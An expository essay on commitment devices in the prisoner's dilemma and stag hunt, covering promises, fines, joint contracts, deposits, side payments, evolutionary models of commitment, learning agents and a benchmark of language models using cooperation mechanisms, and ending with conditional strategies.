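# Commitment devices in the prisoner's dilemma: binding oneself to rules that are not individually best

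## Why agreeing to cooperate is not enough

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. One possible way out is a commitment device, which removes a player's later option to defect or makes the losses from defecting outweigh the gains. Fines and contracts are obvious examples. Philosophers have also argued for less tangible devices, such as a promise, a resolution or a trustworthy character, but they disagree about whether a rational person could use them.

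Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge.

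### Two soldiers at a mountain pass

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a battlefield version of the game in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977). Two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass while an enemy advances. If both stay, they will certainly halt the advance but will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass, overtakes them and captures them. If only one stays, he dies holding off the enemy, and the other has just enough time to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) assigns numbers to these outcomes. Each soldier prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and the first number in each cell is Soldier 1's.

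| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Soldier 2 stays, Soldier 1 gets 2 by staying and 3 by fleeing. If Soldier 2 flees, Soldier 1 gets 0 by staying and 1 by fleeing. Fleeing is better in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates staying. Soldier 2 faces the same payoffs, so both flee and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had stayed. Both fleeing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only his own choice.

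Neither soldier has to assume that the other is rational, or even know what the other wants, because he can work out his best choice from his own four numbers. The argument also does not assume that soldiers are selfish. The numbers stand for whatever each of them cares about, and people with noble aims can face the same dilemma if their aims differ. A soldier who cared more about his comrade's life than about his own escape would have different numbers, and so would be in a different game.

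Suppose the numbers measure how much each outcome matters, and not only its rank, and let p be the probability that Soldier 2 stays. Staying is then worth 2p to Soldier 1, while fleeing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Fleeing is therefore worth exactly 1 more for every value of p, no matter how confident Soldier 1 is that his comrade will stay.

### What talking changes, and what taking turns changes

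Even if the soldiers agree beforehand that both will stay, each still has reason to flee. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk because they do not change the payoffs or bind anyone. If Soldier 1 doubts the other's promise, he flees to avoid dying alone. If he believes it, he still flees, because a comrade who stays gives him time to get away. He also has little reason to believe it. A soldier who has already decided to run gets 3 if the other stays and only 1 if the other runs too, so he will promise to stay as readily as an honest soldier would.

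Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, trace the difficulty to its source. Communication can repair a failure of cooperation that comes from missing information, and in the prisoner's dilemma no information is missing. Both players know the whole table, and more conversation leaves every number in it where it was. (Whether promises between real people are quite so empty is a matter for experiment.)

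In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise* (1740), David Hume argued that a promise would not be intelligible before human conventions had established it, and that even if it were, it would carry no moral obligation. Ullmann-Margalit took a similar view of the mortarmen. On her account, their pledge solves nothing without a commitment to keep pledges and to punish those who break them. The soldiers need some way of chaining themselves to their mortars, literally or figuratively, and she thought that moral norms could serve as the chain.

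Cooperation can still fail when one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Hume also considered this case, with two farmers who have no particular affection for each other: "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow." Each would profit if both helped with both harvests. Suppose their payoffs are the same as the mortarmen's. Tomorrow, if the second farmer has already received help, he gets 2 by returning it and 3 by staying at home. If he has received no help, he gets 0 by helping and 1 by staying at home. He therefore stays at home in either case. The farmer who must act today can foresee this. He will get 0 if he helps and 1 if he doesn't, so he leaves his neighbour to labour alone, and both lose their harvests.

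Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Hume blamed the outcome on a want of "mutual confidence and security". The first farmer is right to suspect that his neighbour would stay at home, although Hume's phrase makes him sound too suspicious.

The Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), argues that it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant after the other party has performed her side, since there is nothing more to gain by keeping it. This view also harms people who reject it. *Game Theory and Ethics* gives the example of Claudia, who must perform first and would never cheat a partner who had kept faith with her, and Laura, who moves second. If Claudia suspects that Laura agrees with the Foole, she expects to get 0 if she keeps her promise. She therefore breaks it in self-defence, Laura understandably does the same, and each gets 1.

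### Where trust would be enough

The stag hunt, a related game whose name comes from a passage in Rousseau, shows how cooperation can fail purely for lack of trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. With the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's payoffs, each gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

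In the stag hunt, a hunter who is sure of his partner wants to cooperate, because the stag is worth 4 to him and a hare is worth 3. If he thinks his partner will turn up with probability p, his expected payoff from hunting the stag is 4p, so he should hunt it when p is above three quarters and take the hare when p is below that. Hunting the stag together and each taking a hare are both equilibria, and the hunters can get stuck in the worse one just because each doubts the other.

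In the stag hunt, talking beforehand can help. A hunter who intends to catch hares gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by luring his partner to the stag. A promise to hunt the stag is therefore somewhat credible, though less so in variants where a hare-hunter does better when he hunts hares alone. The problem disappears if one hunter chooses first and the other sees his choice. The second hunter does best to join a partner who has gone for the stag, and the first, foreseeing this, goes for it.

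The two situations differ in what a player would do if she were certain that the other would cooperate. If she would cooperate too, she lacked only assurance. If she would still defect, the players' incentives conflict, and reassuring her only makes her more confident that she will gain by defecting. Some critics, including Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden, object to using the prisoner's dilemma to model the problem of cooperation among rational agents, because a problem with that structure could have no solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma suggests that the stag hunt might be a better model for situations where cooperation is difficult but still possible. The critics' objection has considerable merit. If the payoff table is complete and the players choose what is best for them, they defect, so any successful remedy must change either the table or the way the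 players choose.

Repeating the game can give people a selfish reason to cooperate. Hobbes replied to the Foole that nobody will enter a covenant with a known covenant-breaker, and the theory of repeated games has made that reply exact. Suppose that after each encounter another follows with probability d, and that everyone uses a rule Sugden formulated in 1986: cooperate with any partner who has never betrayed an innocent one, and defect against the rest. A player with a clean record gets 2 in every round. If she betrays an innocent partner, she gets 3 once and 1 from then on, so with these payoffs she does at least as well by staying honest once d reaches one half. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as collateral, but it is imperfect collateral. People must be able to tell the guilty from the innocent, which gets harder as a community grows, and the same repeated game has many other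 equilibria, some with little cooperation. If everyone knows which round is the last, fully rational players will reason backward from it and defect in every round. A harder question is what two people can achieve in a single encounter, with neither repetition nor reputation.

### Kinds of commitment

Ullmann-Margalit considered mines, discipline and honour as ways out of the dilemma for her soldiers. Mines across the line of retreat remove the option of flight. Military discipline leaves flight possible but punishes it. Since flight gains exactly 1 whatever the other soldier does, any certain penalty greater than 1 makes staying the better choice. Dafoe and colleagues call a device "hard" when it removes options and "soft" when it changes incentives. Mines and discipline are external devices because their force comes from outside the soldier's mind, while honour is internal.

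It is less clear how far internal binding can be relied on. In *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's book, the legal scholar Sunstein (2016) complains that her references to "social pressure" leave open whether people would follow norms if no one were watching. He thinks most of us would follow norms of this sort anyway, and that people pay their taxes because it is right. He offers this as an observation about everyday life and cites no data.

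Guilt fits easily into the table. Suppose that guilt lowers a soldier's payoff by 2 if he deserts a comrade who stays, but that he feels none if both run. Fleeing from a comrade who stays is then worth 1 instead of 3, while staying together is still worth 2, mutual flight 1, and staying alone 0. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, in which staying is best if the other soldier stays and fleeing is best if he flees. Guilt has turned a conflict of incentives into a problem of trust, which is roughly what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri thinks social norms do. Guilt also helps when players move in turn. Claudia can safely perform first if she knows that betraying her would lower Laura's payoff by more than 1 through guilt, even if Claudia would feel no guilt herself.

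David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have defended a more ambitious form of internal binding. It would leave the payoffs as they are but change how players choose, because an agent would still keep to a disposition or plan she had adopted earlier.

A commitment can also be unconditional or conditional, and an unconditional one can leave the person who makes it worse off, even when it is fully credible. Suppose that Soldier 1 chains himself to his mortar and throws away the key while Soldier 2 watches. Soldier 2 gets 2 if he stays and 3 if he flees, so he flees. Soldier 1 then gets 0, instead of the 1 he would have had without the chain.

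Suppose each soldier chooses whether to wear a chain. If both do, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one does, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. These are the same payoffs as in the original table, so neither soldier will chain himself, because each does better without a chain whatever the other does. When each player decides alone whether to make an unconditional commitment, the dilemma only moves to that earlier decision.

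A conditional commitment makes a player's action depend on what the other player does or has committed to do. Suppose Soldier 1 binds himself to stay if and only if Soldier 2 stays. Soldier 2 can then no longer flee while Soldier 1 holds the pass. He gets 2 if he stays and 1 if he flees, so he stays. Only one of the soldiers needs to make such a commitment. Dafoe and colleagues warn that a single agent usually finds conditional commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because she must bind herself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. For example, a soldier could commit to staying by chaining himself to his post, but the chain would not release him if his comrade fled.

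Partly for this reason, many of the conditional commitments that people rely on are joint, meaning that they take effect only when all the parties consent, as a contract does. Several one-sided commitments can also add up to a joint one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states pledge to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote if enough other states make the same pledge. These commitments do not always benefit outsiders. Ullmann-Margalit noted that the law sometimes has good reason to keep people in a prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law does this to competing firms.

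Finally, a commitment may be visible to the other player or hidden from her. Soldier 1's conditional commitment works by changing what Soldier 2 expects, so if Soldier 2 does not know about it, he reasons as before and runs. Soldier 2 must see that Soldier 1 means to stay, and also that Soldier 1 will be unable or unwilling to change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma raises the question of why, even if people could read each other's intentions perfectly, they should expect someone to carry out an intention when he would gain by ignoring it.

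### Rules that are not individually best

Under the rule "stay if and only if the other stays", a soldier whose counterpart stays gets 2 by following the rule and would get 3 by breaking it. The rule is therefore non-ideal, meaning that in some foreseeable case it requires its follower to do something worse for himself than another available act. The same is true of any rule for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Because flight dominates, a soldier gets 1 less than he would by running whenever he follows a rule that requires him to stay. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the rule "hunt stag if your partner does" never requires a sacrifice.

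A large enough penalty for fleeing makes staying the best choice for each soldier. Without a penalty, or guilt that acts as one, each soldier still does better by fleeing, even after agreeing to stay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory and ethics, critics of Gauthier and McClennen have questioned what it could even mean to bind oneself to a rule that is not individually best, and have described cases where keeping the commitment serves neither the agent's short-run nor long-run interests.

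For any proposed commitment, we need to know whether an agent can bind herself to a non-ideal rule, so that she still follows it when breaking it would pay, and whether this binding produces cooperation. The first does not guarantee the second. The soldier in chains has bound himself, but he still dies alone at the pass. Hume's second farmer might be someone who would always repay a day's work, but if his neighbour cannot tell this, both harvests still rot.

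## Commitments enforced from outside: deposits, penalties and contracts

Hume's second farmer could have saved both harvests if his neighbour had been able to sue him. Suppose a court fines anyone who accepts a day's help and does not return it, and the fine reduces his payoff by 1.5. Once his own corn is in, the second farmer gets 2 by helping and 1.5 by staying at home, so he helps. His neighbour can work this out the day before, so he can safely help first. The neighbour needs to know only the size of the fine and whether the court will collect it, not anything about the second farmer's character.

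### How large a penalty has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. A fine f for defecting makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator if T − f is less than R, and to a defector if P − f is less than S. For cooperation to be best whatever the other player does, f must therefore exceed both T − R and P − S. If T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, both differences are 1, so any fine above 1 is enough if it is certain to be imposed.

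The gain from deserting is not always the same whether the comrade stays or flees. Suppose deserting a comrade who stays were worth 4 to a soldier instead of 3. With a fine of 1.5, he would stay if his comrade fled, since he would get 0 instead of −0.5, but he would still flee if his comrade stayed, since he would get 2.5 instead of 2. The army would need a fine above 2 to make him stay in both cases. The fine would also have to be larger if some deserters got away. If the military police catch one deserter in four, the expected fine is a quarter of the official one, so even with the original payoffs the official fine has to be more than 4.

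According to *First carrot, then stick*, a study of incentives in groups, people cooperate whenever the reward for cooperating or the penalty for defecting exceeds the gap between a defector's payoff and a cooperator's. Which incentive is cheaper for an authority depends on how many people already cooperate. When nearly everyone does, the authority rarely has to impose fines but has to keep paying rewards. When nearly everyone defects, rewards cost little and fines are expensive to impose.

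People sometimes respond to smaller fines than the formula requires. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which fines too small to change anyone's dominant strategy still increased cooperation significantly, while rewards alone helped only a little. The paper suggests that the fines may have worked by drawing attention to misbehaviour. The game was a commons dilemma, so the result may not carry over to two strangers who meet once.

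A court can do more than impose fines. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* points out that legal agreements usually state more precisely what counts as keeping them, and that the law can sometimes force a person to perform. If someone has promised an item in exchange for a service and then withholds it, a court can seize the item and hand it over. Seizure removes her option to defect and pay a fine, which she would take whenever the fine was too low.

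### Tying one's own hands

A person can benefit from being liable to a fine. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a person can gain by giving up some of his freedom, provided that others can see he has done so and that he cannot easily take it back. Much of his account concerns threats, but it applies to promises as well. He observed that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right is valuable, though strange to want, because a company nobody can sue will find it hard to borrow money or do business with anyone it might harm.

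Hume's second farmer is in the same position. Without a court he gets 1, because his neighbour does not trust him enough to help. A court raises his payoff to 2, and he never pays the fine.

If both soldiers choose at the same time and only one is liable, he is as exposed as the soldier who chained himself to his mortar. Either both must be liable, or Soldier 1's liability must depend on Soldier 2 accepting the same liability.

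### A contract that binds only if both sign

Suppose a lawyer offers the soldiers a contract. If both sign, both must stay, and the penalty for breaking the contract is large enough to make them do so. If either refuses, the contract lapses and they play the original game, in which both flee.

| | Soldier 2 signs | Soldier 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 signs** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Soldier 1 refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

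If Soldier 2 signs, Soldier 1 gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. If Soldier 2 refuses, Soldier 1 gets 1 either way. Signing is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better, so it weakly dominates refusing. The chains in the previous section had the opposite effect because an unchained soldier could exploit a chained one. Here, a soldier who refuses to sign can't exploit the other because the other isn't bound to stay.

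Both refusing is still an equilibrium, since neither soldier gains by being the only one to sign, but it is rather fragile, because a soldier who thinks there is any chance the other will sign does better to sign too. A fee for signing makes it more stable. Suppose each soldier must pay the lawyer k to sign, even if the contract then lapses, and let p be the probability that the other signs. Signing is worth 1 + p − k and refusing is worth 1, so a soldier should sign only if p is greater than k. If the fee is 0.3 and each soldier thinks the other will sign with probability 0.2, both will refuse, although both would gain from the contract. If they paid the fee only when both had signed, any fee below 1 would be worth paying.

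### Deposits and payments for cooperating

In a 2009 paper on providing public goods without strong institutions, Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed a scheme for cases where an authority is too weak to collect fines. Before the game, each player can hand a deposit to a neutral party. If everyone pays, the neutral party returns the deposits of players who cooperate and keeps the rest. If anyone refuses, those who paid get their deposits back at once, and everyone plays without any commitment.

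With the soldiers' payoffs, the deposit has to be more than 1. Suppose it is 1.5 and both soldiers have paid. If his comrade stays, a soldier gets 2 by staying and 1.5 by deserting. If his comrade deserts, he gets 0 by staying and −0.5 by deserting. Both therefore stay, and the choice of whether to pay the deposit has the same payoffs as the contract above. The neutral party never has to collect money from a deserter, because it already holds his deposit. But the players must have the money to begin with, and they must trust whoever holds it.

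In Hal Varian's compensation mechanism, published in 1994, each player first announces how much she will pay the other for cooperating, and then both choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. If each offers 1.1, a player gets 0.1 more by cooperating than by defecting, so both cooperate.

Players also benefit from making the offer. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, that in this version of the dilemma a cooperator gives up 1 and the other player gains 2. A player who pays 1.1 for the other's cooperation therefore gains 0.9, whatever the other has offered her. Both players offer just above 1, the payments cancel out, and each ends up with 2.

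James Andreoni and Varian tested the scheme in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999). Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma with and without an opening stage in which each could offer to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation was considerably more common with the offers but fell well short of the full cooperation the theory predicts. Andreoni and Varian thought that the subjects' tastes for cooperation and equal shares had interacted with the incentives. The theory does not account for a person who resents a low offer and so might defect even though accepting it would earn them more.

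Varian's scheme also depends on players being able to reward only each other's cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) that side payments will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to them without the other's agreement. Jackson and Wilkie's players can attach payments to any outcome, which lets them undermine each other's offers. Some later schemes therefore require the players to accept a contract before it takes effect. Somebody must still enforce the payments, because a player who has promised 1.1 for help she has already received has the same reason to default as Hume's farmer. Some goods also lose their value when they change hands, such as an item that its owner is emotionally attached to, an example Tewolde and colleagues give.

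### Why dilemmas persist

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Andreou argues that people can recognise a prisoner's dilemma, want to cooperate, and still not escape it, because a suitable commitment device may be hard to identify or unavailable. Failing to use one therefore does not show that they never really wanted to cooperate. She draws on her work on procrastination, which she treats as a dilemma between a person's present and future selves. A woman who wants a comfortable retirement may prefer, on every payday, that her future selves do the saving. She could arrange an automatic transfer, but that is a chore she can also put off. Andreou calls this second-order procrastination, and thinks it can happen to someone who seriously cares about the goal.

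Between two people the obstacles are more mundane. Somebody has to write the agreement, watch the parties and collect the penalty. Models of institutional incentives usually assume that an authority already exists to do this. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* explicitly assumes an external decision maker, such as the United Nations or the European Union, with a budget to spend on changing people's behaviour. People without such an authority would have to create and fund one, and each would prefer that the others paid for it.

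The enforcer may also have its own interests. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem on blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers where programs can carry out agreements automatically. Whoever decides the order of transactions can see what others are about to do and insert a profitable trade just before or after theirs. A mediator who vouches for other parties can take bribes to misreport, and may risk little if no single party can prove it.

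Sun and colleagues describe two ways to guarantee that a program keeps to its commitment. One is a cryptographic proof, which they report made even fairly small neural networks run 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to monitor the parties and penalise breaches, which needs less computation but fails when a single breach is extremely profitable. They mention incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million. The fine condition applies here too, since a penalty large enough to deter ordinary breaches may be too small to deter an exceptionally profitable one. Most of these researchers work for blockchain organisations, and one works for an investment firm, so they have some interest in the decentralised devices they recommend, although the problems they describe are real.

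Larger groups have a further difficulty. Tewolde and colleagues use a public goods game in which three players each start with 1 and can contribute it or keep it. Each contribution gives each of the three players 0.5. Each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2.

Suppose a contract binds only those who sign it, and two of three players have signed. The third gets 1.5 by signing and 2 by refusing, so she refuses, and the signers do no better than they would without a contract. If the contract takes effect only when all three sign, her refusal leaves everyone with 1, so she does better by signing. But then one stubborn or confused person can block the agreement, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

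*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) examines how many members must commit before an agreement takes effect, using simulations in which players interact with their neighbours. Without rewards or penalties, only players who refused to commit survived when the threshold was below three, only committers survived when it was above three, and both survived when it was exactly three. Many of the surviving committers were impostors who joined agreements and then defected, so a high threshold did not ensure that everyone cooperated.

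### Who pays to arrange the agreement

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, built the cost of arranging a commitment into an evolutionary model. Players meet in pairs, play once, and tend to copy others who have done better. Before playing, a "proposer" offers her partner a deal to cooperate and pays k to set it up. If her partner accepts and then defects, he must pay her compensation δ. If he refuses, they do not play, and both get 0. When two proposers meet, only one needs to pay, so on average each pays k/2.

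Proposers face four other kinds of player. Unconditional cooperators accept any deal and honour it. Plain defectors refuse all deals. Fake committers accept and then defect, hoping that the compensation will be small. Free-riders never pay for a deal themselves, but cooperate if someone else proposes one and defect otherwise.

In the simplest version of the game, a player who cooperates loses c and her partner gains a larger amount b. Han and colleagues ask when proposers are "risk-dominant" over another type, which means that in a large population, a lone proposer is more likely to take over a group of that type than a lone player of that type is to take over a group of proposers. This happens when proposers have the higher average payoff if every player is equally likely to meet either type.

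In a population of proposers and free-riders, a proposer gets b − c − k/2 from another proposer and b − c − k from a free-rider. A free-rider gets b − c from a proposer and nothing from another free-rider. The proposer therefore does better on average against the two types if k is less than 2(b − c)/3. By the same calculation, proposers do better than fake committers if the compensation δ exceeds c + 3k/4, which is the cost of cooperating plus three-quarters of the cost of the deal. Plain defectors are easier to beat because they refuse the deal and gain nothing from proposers.

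In their simulations b is 2 and c is 1, so each payoff is 1 less than in the soldiers' game. Proposers then need k to be below two thirds. If k is a quarter, the compensation must be more than about 1.19. If a breaker can be made to pay only half the time, the compensation must be twice as large, because this minimum applies to the average amount that proposers receive.

Within these limits, the simulated population of 100 consisted entirely of proposers most of the time. Unconditional cooperators, who avoid the cost of proposing, sometimes replaced some of them. Defectors then exploited the cooperators, and proposers eventually displaced the defectors. When k was too high, free-riders took over instead, and cooperation collapsed because they defect against each other.

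Proposers can protect themselves by asking partners to share the cost of arranging the deal, k, and refusing to play with those who won't. Sharing raises the limit on k to 2(b − c), three times the limit without it. When deals are nearly free to arrange, proposers who ask partners to share the cost do slightly worse than those who don't, because asking puts off some partners who would have cooperated.

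Han and colleagues also compared these deals with costly punishment, in which players pay to punish defectors without a prior agreement. For an equally small cost, punishers had to inflict a penalty of about 14 to reach the level of cooperation that proposers achieved. Punishment did better when the cost was high, because it also penalized free-riders. However, people can also punish cooperators, whereas a proposer can claim compensation only from someone who accepted her deal.

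The timing of the cost also matters. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) compared proposers who pay only after a partner has accepted with proposers who pay before knowing whether the partner will accept. Proposers who paid after acceptance did well by themselves, and free-riders only slightly lowered the level of cooperation. When proposers paid beforehand, removing the free-riders allowed plain defectors to take over.

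The payoffs explain this surprising result. In a population of defectors, a proposer who pays in advance loses k every time and soon dies out. A free-rider does as well there as a defector, because he defects too, so free-riders can become common by chance. With the payoffs above and k at a quarter, once free-riders make up more than a quarter of the population, enough players accept a proposer's offer for him to come out ahead. A deposit-refund version gave much the same results as paying after acceptance, which is a point in favour of Gerber and Wichardt's design.

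Lowering the cost of arranging a commitment does not always increase cooperation. In *Words are not Wind* (2023), a model where players track each other's reputations, cooperation fell when its benefits were very high compared with that cost. Players who entered agreements to trick their partners became more common in those conditions, which may explain the fall.

The terms of the agreement can also leave a loophole. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players walk away after committing. Walking away gave both players a modest payoff, between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Players became slightly more willing to commit, but they then mostly walked away, and cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as committing had any cost.

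Song and Han next added an institution that rewards people for honouring their commitments. Under a strict rule, which rewarded only those who cooperated, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to make cooperation widespread. A flexible rule also rewarded players who left, and some players then committed, collected the reward and left. The flexible rule could still produce higher total welfare when leaving was worth a lot and the budget for rewards was small, a benefit that an institution would miss if it counted only how many people cooperate.

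### Learning agents and language models

These models assume that players already know which agreements are available. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether artificial agents could learn to find them by trial and error. Their prisoner's dilemma payoffs are the soldiers' payoffs minus 3. Each agent proposes an action for itself and, after seeing both proposals, decides whether to commit. If both commit, the software carries out the proposals. If either declines, both act freely. This is the sign-or-refuse contract with an added stage in which the agents write the terms.

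Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game, and noted that mutual defection is one too. Their agents, which learn partly by estimating how their own proposals will affect the other's decision to commit, converged on mutual cooperation. They proposed cooperation and committed to it with a probability close to 1, while their probability of cooperating without a commitment fell to 0. They also rejected proposals that they cooperate while the other defected, so a partner that always proposed to defect could not exploit them. Agents trained independently with a standard method converged on mutual defection. So did agents that could agree on payments to each other, apparently because they never found a contract that both would accept.

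In a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 and 10 players, agents accepted joint proposals more than 99 per cent of the time, even though one refusal cancels the deal. Training in this version made acceptance more likely by penalising agents for proposing deals that would leave any player worse off than having no agreement. The software also enforced every commitment perfectly and at no cost. The experiments therefore test whether agents can learn to negotiate a useful contract, but provide very little evidence about whether anyone could enforce it.

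CoopEval compares several mechanisms using language models from 2024 and 2025. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told each to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played every possible match-up three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

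Under the contract mechanism, each model proposed payments between players that depended on their actions. The models voted on the proposals and then decided whether to accept the winning one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract might require a player who defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 1.5. If the other player cooperates, a player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5, instead of 3, by defecting. If the other player defects, a player gets 1.5, instead of 0, by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore best whatever the other player does, and no outside party has to supply any money.

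Under mediation, the models could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. A good plan is for the mediator to cooperate on everyone's behalf if all the models delegate, and otherwise to defect on behalf of those that did. Delegating under that plan is much like signing a contract that binds only if everyone signs. Under the other mechanisms, the models played repeatedly, either with the same partner or with changing partners whose history they could see.

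The table gives average welfare in the four games, on a scale from 0 per cent (everyone defects) to 100 per cent (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, longer chain of history | 23% | not calculated |
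| Changing partners, partner's own history | 32% | not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, although the proof covers a weaker kind of equilibrium for the version that shows only a partner's own history. The differences therefore come from how well the models used the mechanisms. Contracts seem to have done best because one good proposal was often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did, and the models accepted winning contracts at high rates. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have benefited them, which accounts for most of the gap between mediation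 and contracts.

The gains from contracts were uneven. With all six models equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent on the table's scale, which is better than if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 56 per cent. Contracts were also the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate in the stag hunt, where they needed no penalty and only had to trust each other. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

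## Conditional commitments and programs that read each other

A contract depends on someone outside the game to collect the penalty. Two soldiers without a court might instead bind themselves to rules that each can read, and the obvious rule is "I will stay if you stay". One soldier's commitment to this rule is enough to get both to stay if the other sees it and then chooses freely. When both commit to it, each soldier's action depends on the other's, so it is unclear what either will do.

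### Imitators and opposers

An imitator is a soldier who stays if the other stays and runs if the other runs. When two imitators meet, their rules allow both to stay or both to run. Each soldier gets 2 if both stay and 1 if both run, but the rules don't determine which happens.

An opposer does the reverse of whatever the other soldier does. Suppose he meets an imitator, who does the same as the other soldier. The opposer breaks his rule if both stay or both run, and the imitator breaks his if one stays and the other runs. No outcome fits both rules, so at least one soldier has made a commitment he can't keep.

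*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) proposes a convention for such cases. If only one outcome fits both rules, that outcome happens. If several fit and one is at least as good for both players as every other, that one happens. Otherwise both players get the worst payoff in the game. Under this convention two imitators cooperate and get 2 each. Neither gains by switching rules, since against an imitator a player gets 2 by always cooperating, 1 by always defecting and 0 by doing the opposite of the imitator.

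The convention is somewhat arbitrary, and the outcomes it can support depend heavily on how harsh it is. Bastianello and Ismail point out that with four or more players it can support any outcome, however bad, because the players can choose rules that give everybody the worst payoff if anyone departs from that outcome. Somebody must also apply the convention. Bastianello and Ismail suggest that players could hand their rules to a trusted third party or settle conflicts by an agreed method such as tossing a coin. Using a third party brings back the outsider that the soldiers were trying to do without.

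### Howard's hierarchy

Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study conditional strategies systematically, avoided the circle by arranging them in levels. At the bottom level, each soldier stays or runs. One level up, Soldier 2 can choose among four rules (always stay, always run, do what Soldier 1 does, or do the opposite), while Soldier 1 still stays or runs. On the next level, Soldier 1 can make his action depend on which of the four rules Soldier 2 has chosen. A rule can refer only to rules on lower levels, so every pair of rules has exactly one outcome.

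Cooperation is not an equilibrium when only one player's choice is conditional. If Soldier 1 stays and Soldier 2 imitates him, both get 2. But Soldier 2 would get 3 by always running, and Soldier 1 cannot respond to the change. If Soldier 1 can respond to Soldier 2's rule, he can protect himself by staying if Soldier 2 is an imitator and running otherwise.

| Soldier 2's rule | Soldier 1 | Soldier 2 | Soldier 2's payoff |
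|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | runs | stays | 0 |
| Always run | runs | runs | 1 |
| Imitate | stays | stays | 2 |
| Oppose | runs | stays | 0 |

Soldier 2 does best to imitate. If Soldier 2 imitates, Soldier 1 can't do better than to stay, because running would get him 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and Howard showed that the same is true on every higher level.

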